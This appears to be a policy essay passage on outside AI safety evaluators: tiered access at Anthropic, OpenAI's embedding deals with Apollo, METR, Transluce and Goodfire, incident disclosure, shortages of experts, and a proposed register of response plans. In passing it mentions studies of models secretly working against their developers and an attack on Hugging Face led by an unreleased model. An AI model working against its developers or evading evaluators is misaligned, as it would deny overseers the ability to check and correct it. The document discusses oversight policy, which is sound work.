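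Companies can also give more access to evaluators they have come to trust. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact some information. Those in the top tier also get employee-level access.

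METR moved up in roughly this way. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted risk report from Anthropic, and by October it had staff inside the company. Giving evaluators access in stages limits the damage if one turns out to be careless. But the company decides who moves up, so an evaluator in the lowest tier has a reason not to annoy it.

### The pledge to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same. But Reuters reported in October that in negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

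Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, apart from a few excluded subjects. (METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving began before the pledge and was a separate project.)

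OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Apollo Research will investigate whether models secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. The table compares three of the arrangements.

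| Arrangement | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can redact narrow categories but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Conversations only with approved employees, unless OpenAI is informed | OpenAI can redact confidential information. What employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
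| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions. Nothing on models used only inside the company |

Anthropic has come much closer to the pledge than OpenAI has. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

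The blogger Zvi welcomes the pilots in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The ban on publishing results about internal models is also a serious limit. An unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face, and Transluce couldn't publish its findings about such a model, though it could share them with the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report.

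Six people may be too few even with excellent access. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and have decades of practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

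Journalists get no access under any of these arrangements. They have to rely on published reports, leaks and employees willing to talk, so they depend more than anyone on evaluators' freedom to describe what they weren't allowed to see.

### When reports and plans help attackers

Incident reports and published safety plans can also show attackers where a developer is weak. Software companies have long had a similar problem with security flaws, which they usually disclose privately first and publicly later. When OpenAI finds a flaw in someone else's software, it normally tells the maker privately and waits for consent before publishing, according to its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). People who find flaws in OpenAI's products must keep the details confidential until the company authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days under its *Coordinated vulnerability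 disclosure policy*.

Developers could keep the method behind an AI incident private until they have repaired the flaw. But if no repair exists, the delay might never end, and a company that chose its own disclosure date could delay disclosure to hide an embarrassment. A fixed deadline that only a regulator could extend would reduce that temptation.

The office that collects the reports would hold a list of every developer's unrepaired weaknesses, which a foreign intelligence service would badly want. A reporting law therefore needs good security in government as well as at the companies.

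### Competition for the same experts

Companies, evaluators and governments all want the few people who can examine a frontier model. Suppose there are 40 such people outside the companies, and a law requires annual audits of ten developers. If each audit takes six people four months, the audits use

10 × 6 × 4/12 = 20 person-years,

or half of everyone's time. If the government then hires ten of the 40 for other work, the audits take two-thirds of what is left. Less time remains for inventing new tests, which might have found a danger that no auditor was looking for.

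The investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests how a shortage of people and time affects the work. Three outside researchers had six days in total at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than a person's.

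The shortage of evaluators also makes it harder to insist on their independence. METR and Transluce don't accept payment from the companies for these assessments, so they must find money elsewhere. Accenture, a large consultancy, could supply many more people, but Anthropic pays it directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. That rule seems sensible, but it would make the shortage worse at first.

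### Where the measures need one another

Field-building is the obvious remedy for a shortage of experts, and it supplies staff for every other measure. But the recruits go to employers who can pay them. If evaluators and government agencies have no vacancies, the graduates of a training programme mostly go to AI companies. Funding independent jobs can therefore improve the effect of a fellowship even if the fellowship stays the same.

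Forecasting and progress tracking help evaluators decide what to test next. Suppose a set of tests is hard enough to last 12 months at the old rate of progress. If models improve twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the tests will last six months, and evaluators who don't know about the change will start on replacements too late. Evaluations also give forecasters their best data.

For reports to be useful, officials have to understand them. A government with skilled staff could also ease the dispute over redactions, because evaluators could send it the evidence they can't publish. At present, only a committee connected to the company under assessment is guaranteed to read Transluce's full report. But the public would still have to trust somebody, and anyone who fears an abusive government may not want it to hold the unredacted version.

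### Mengesha's case for coordinated response

Even if all these measures worked well together, some incidents would still happen. Isaak Mengesha proposes a public register of response plans because, he argues, developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures, through tests, release decisions and limits on use, and neglect what companies and governments would do together when prevention fails. He thinks 99% reliability wouldn't be enough. A safeguard that reliable has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent challenges.

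He blames this gap on incentives. Everyone benefits from a coordinated response, but the companies that prepare for it bear the costs. He also cites experiments in which players have to contribute to a common effort to avoid a climate disaster. Cooperation collapses when they don't know where the threshold is. The experiments support only part of his argument, since companies would learn from a register how others plan to respond but not how close the danger is.

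A register could still reveal plans that don't fit together. Suppose thieves are running a stolen model on a cloud company's computers. The developer plans to ask the cloud company to shut the model down, the cloud company plans to wait for a court order, and the government assumes one of them will act within an hour. Each plan looks reasonable alone, and unless somebody compared them, nobody would notice the problem until an emergency.

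The six proposals mostly share this gap. Security and evaluations are mainly preventive, while forecasting and field-building provide information and people but don't establish who should act. Reporting and government expertise come closer to filling the gap. CNAS's emergency exercises and Ortega's response agency would fill much of it, but under California's current rules, officials can't warn another developer that has the same weakness.

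Whether money should move from prevention to response depends on how much of the expected harm from AI comes from recoverable incidents. Suppose a certain sum could either prevent 10% of incidents of every kind or reduce the harm from recoverable ones by 20%. Response is then the better use of the money only if recoverable incidents account for more than half of the expected harm. Someone who mainly fears extinction would put that share much lower, because nobody can respond after extinction. Mengesha himself says that prevention still matters most for existential risk.

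His proposal also competes with the other measures for skilled people, whom companies would need to write the plans. Detailed plans could help an attacker, so he suggests restricting who may read them. He admits that companies might file plans they can't carry out, or treat filing a plan as enough preparation. Regular exercises would expose some of the unworkable plans. He thinks a first version of the register would need little more than those exercises, a set of scenarios, a few willing participants and somebody to review what they file.
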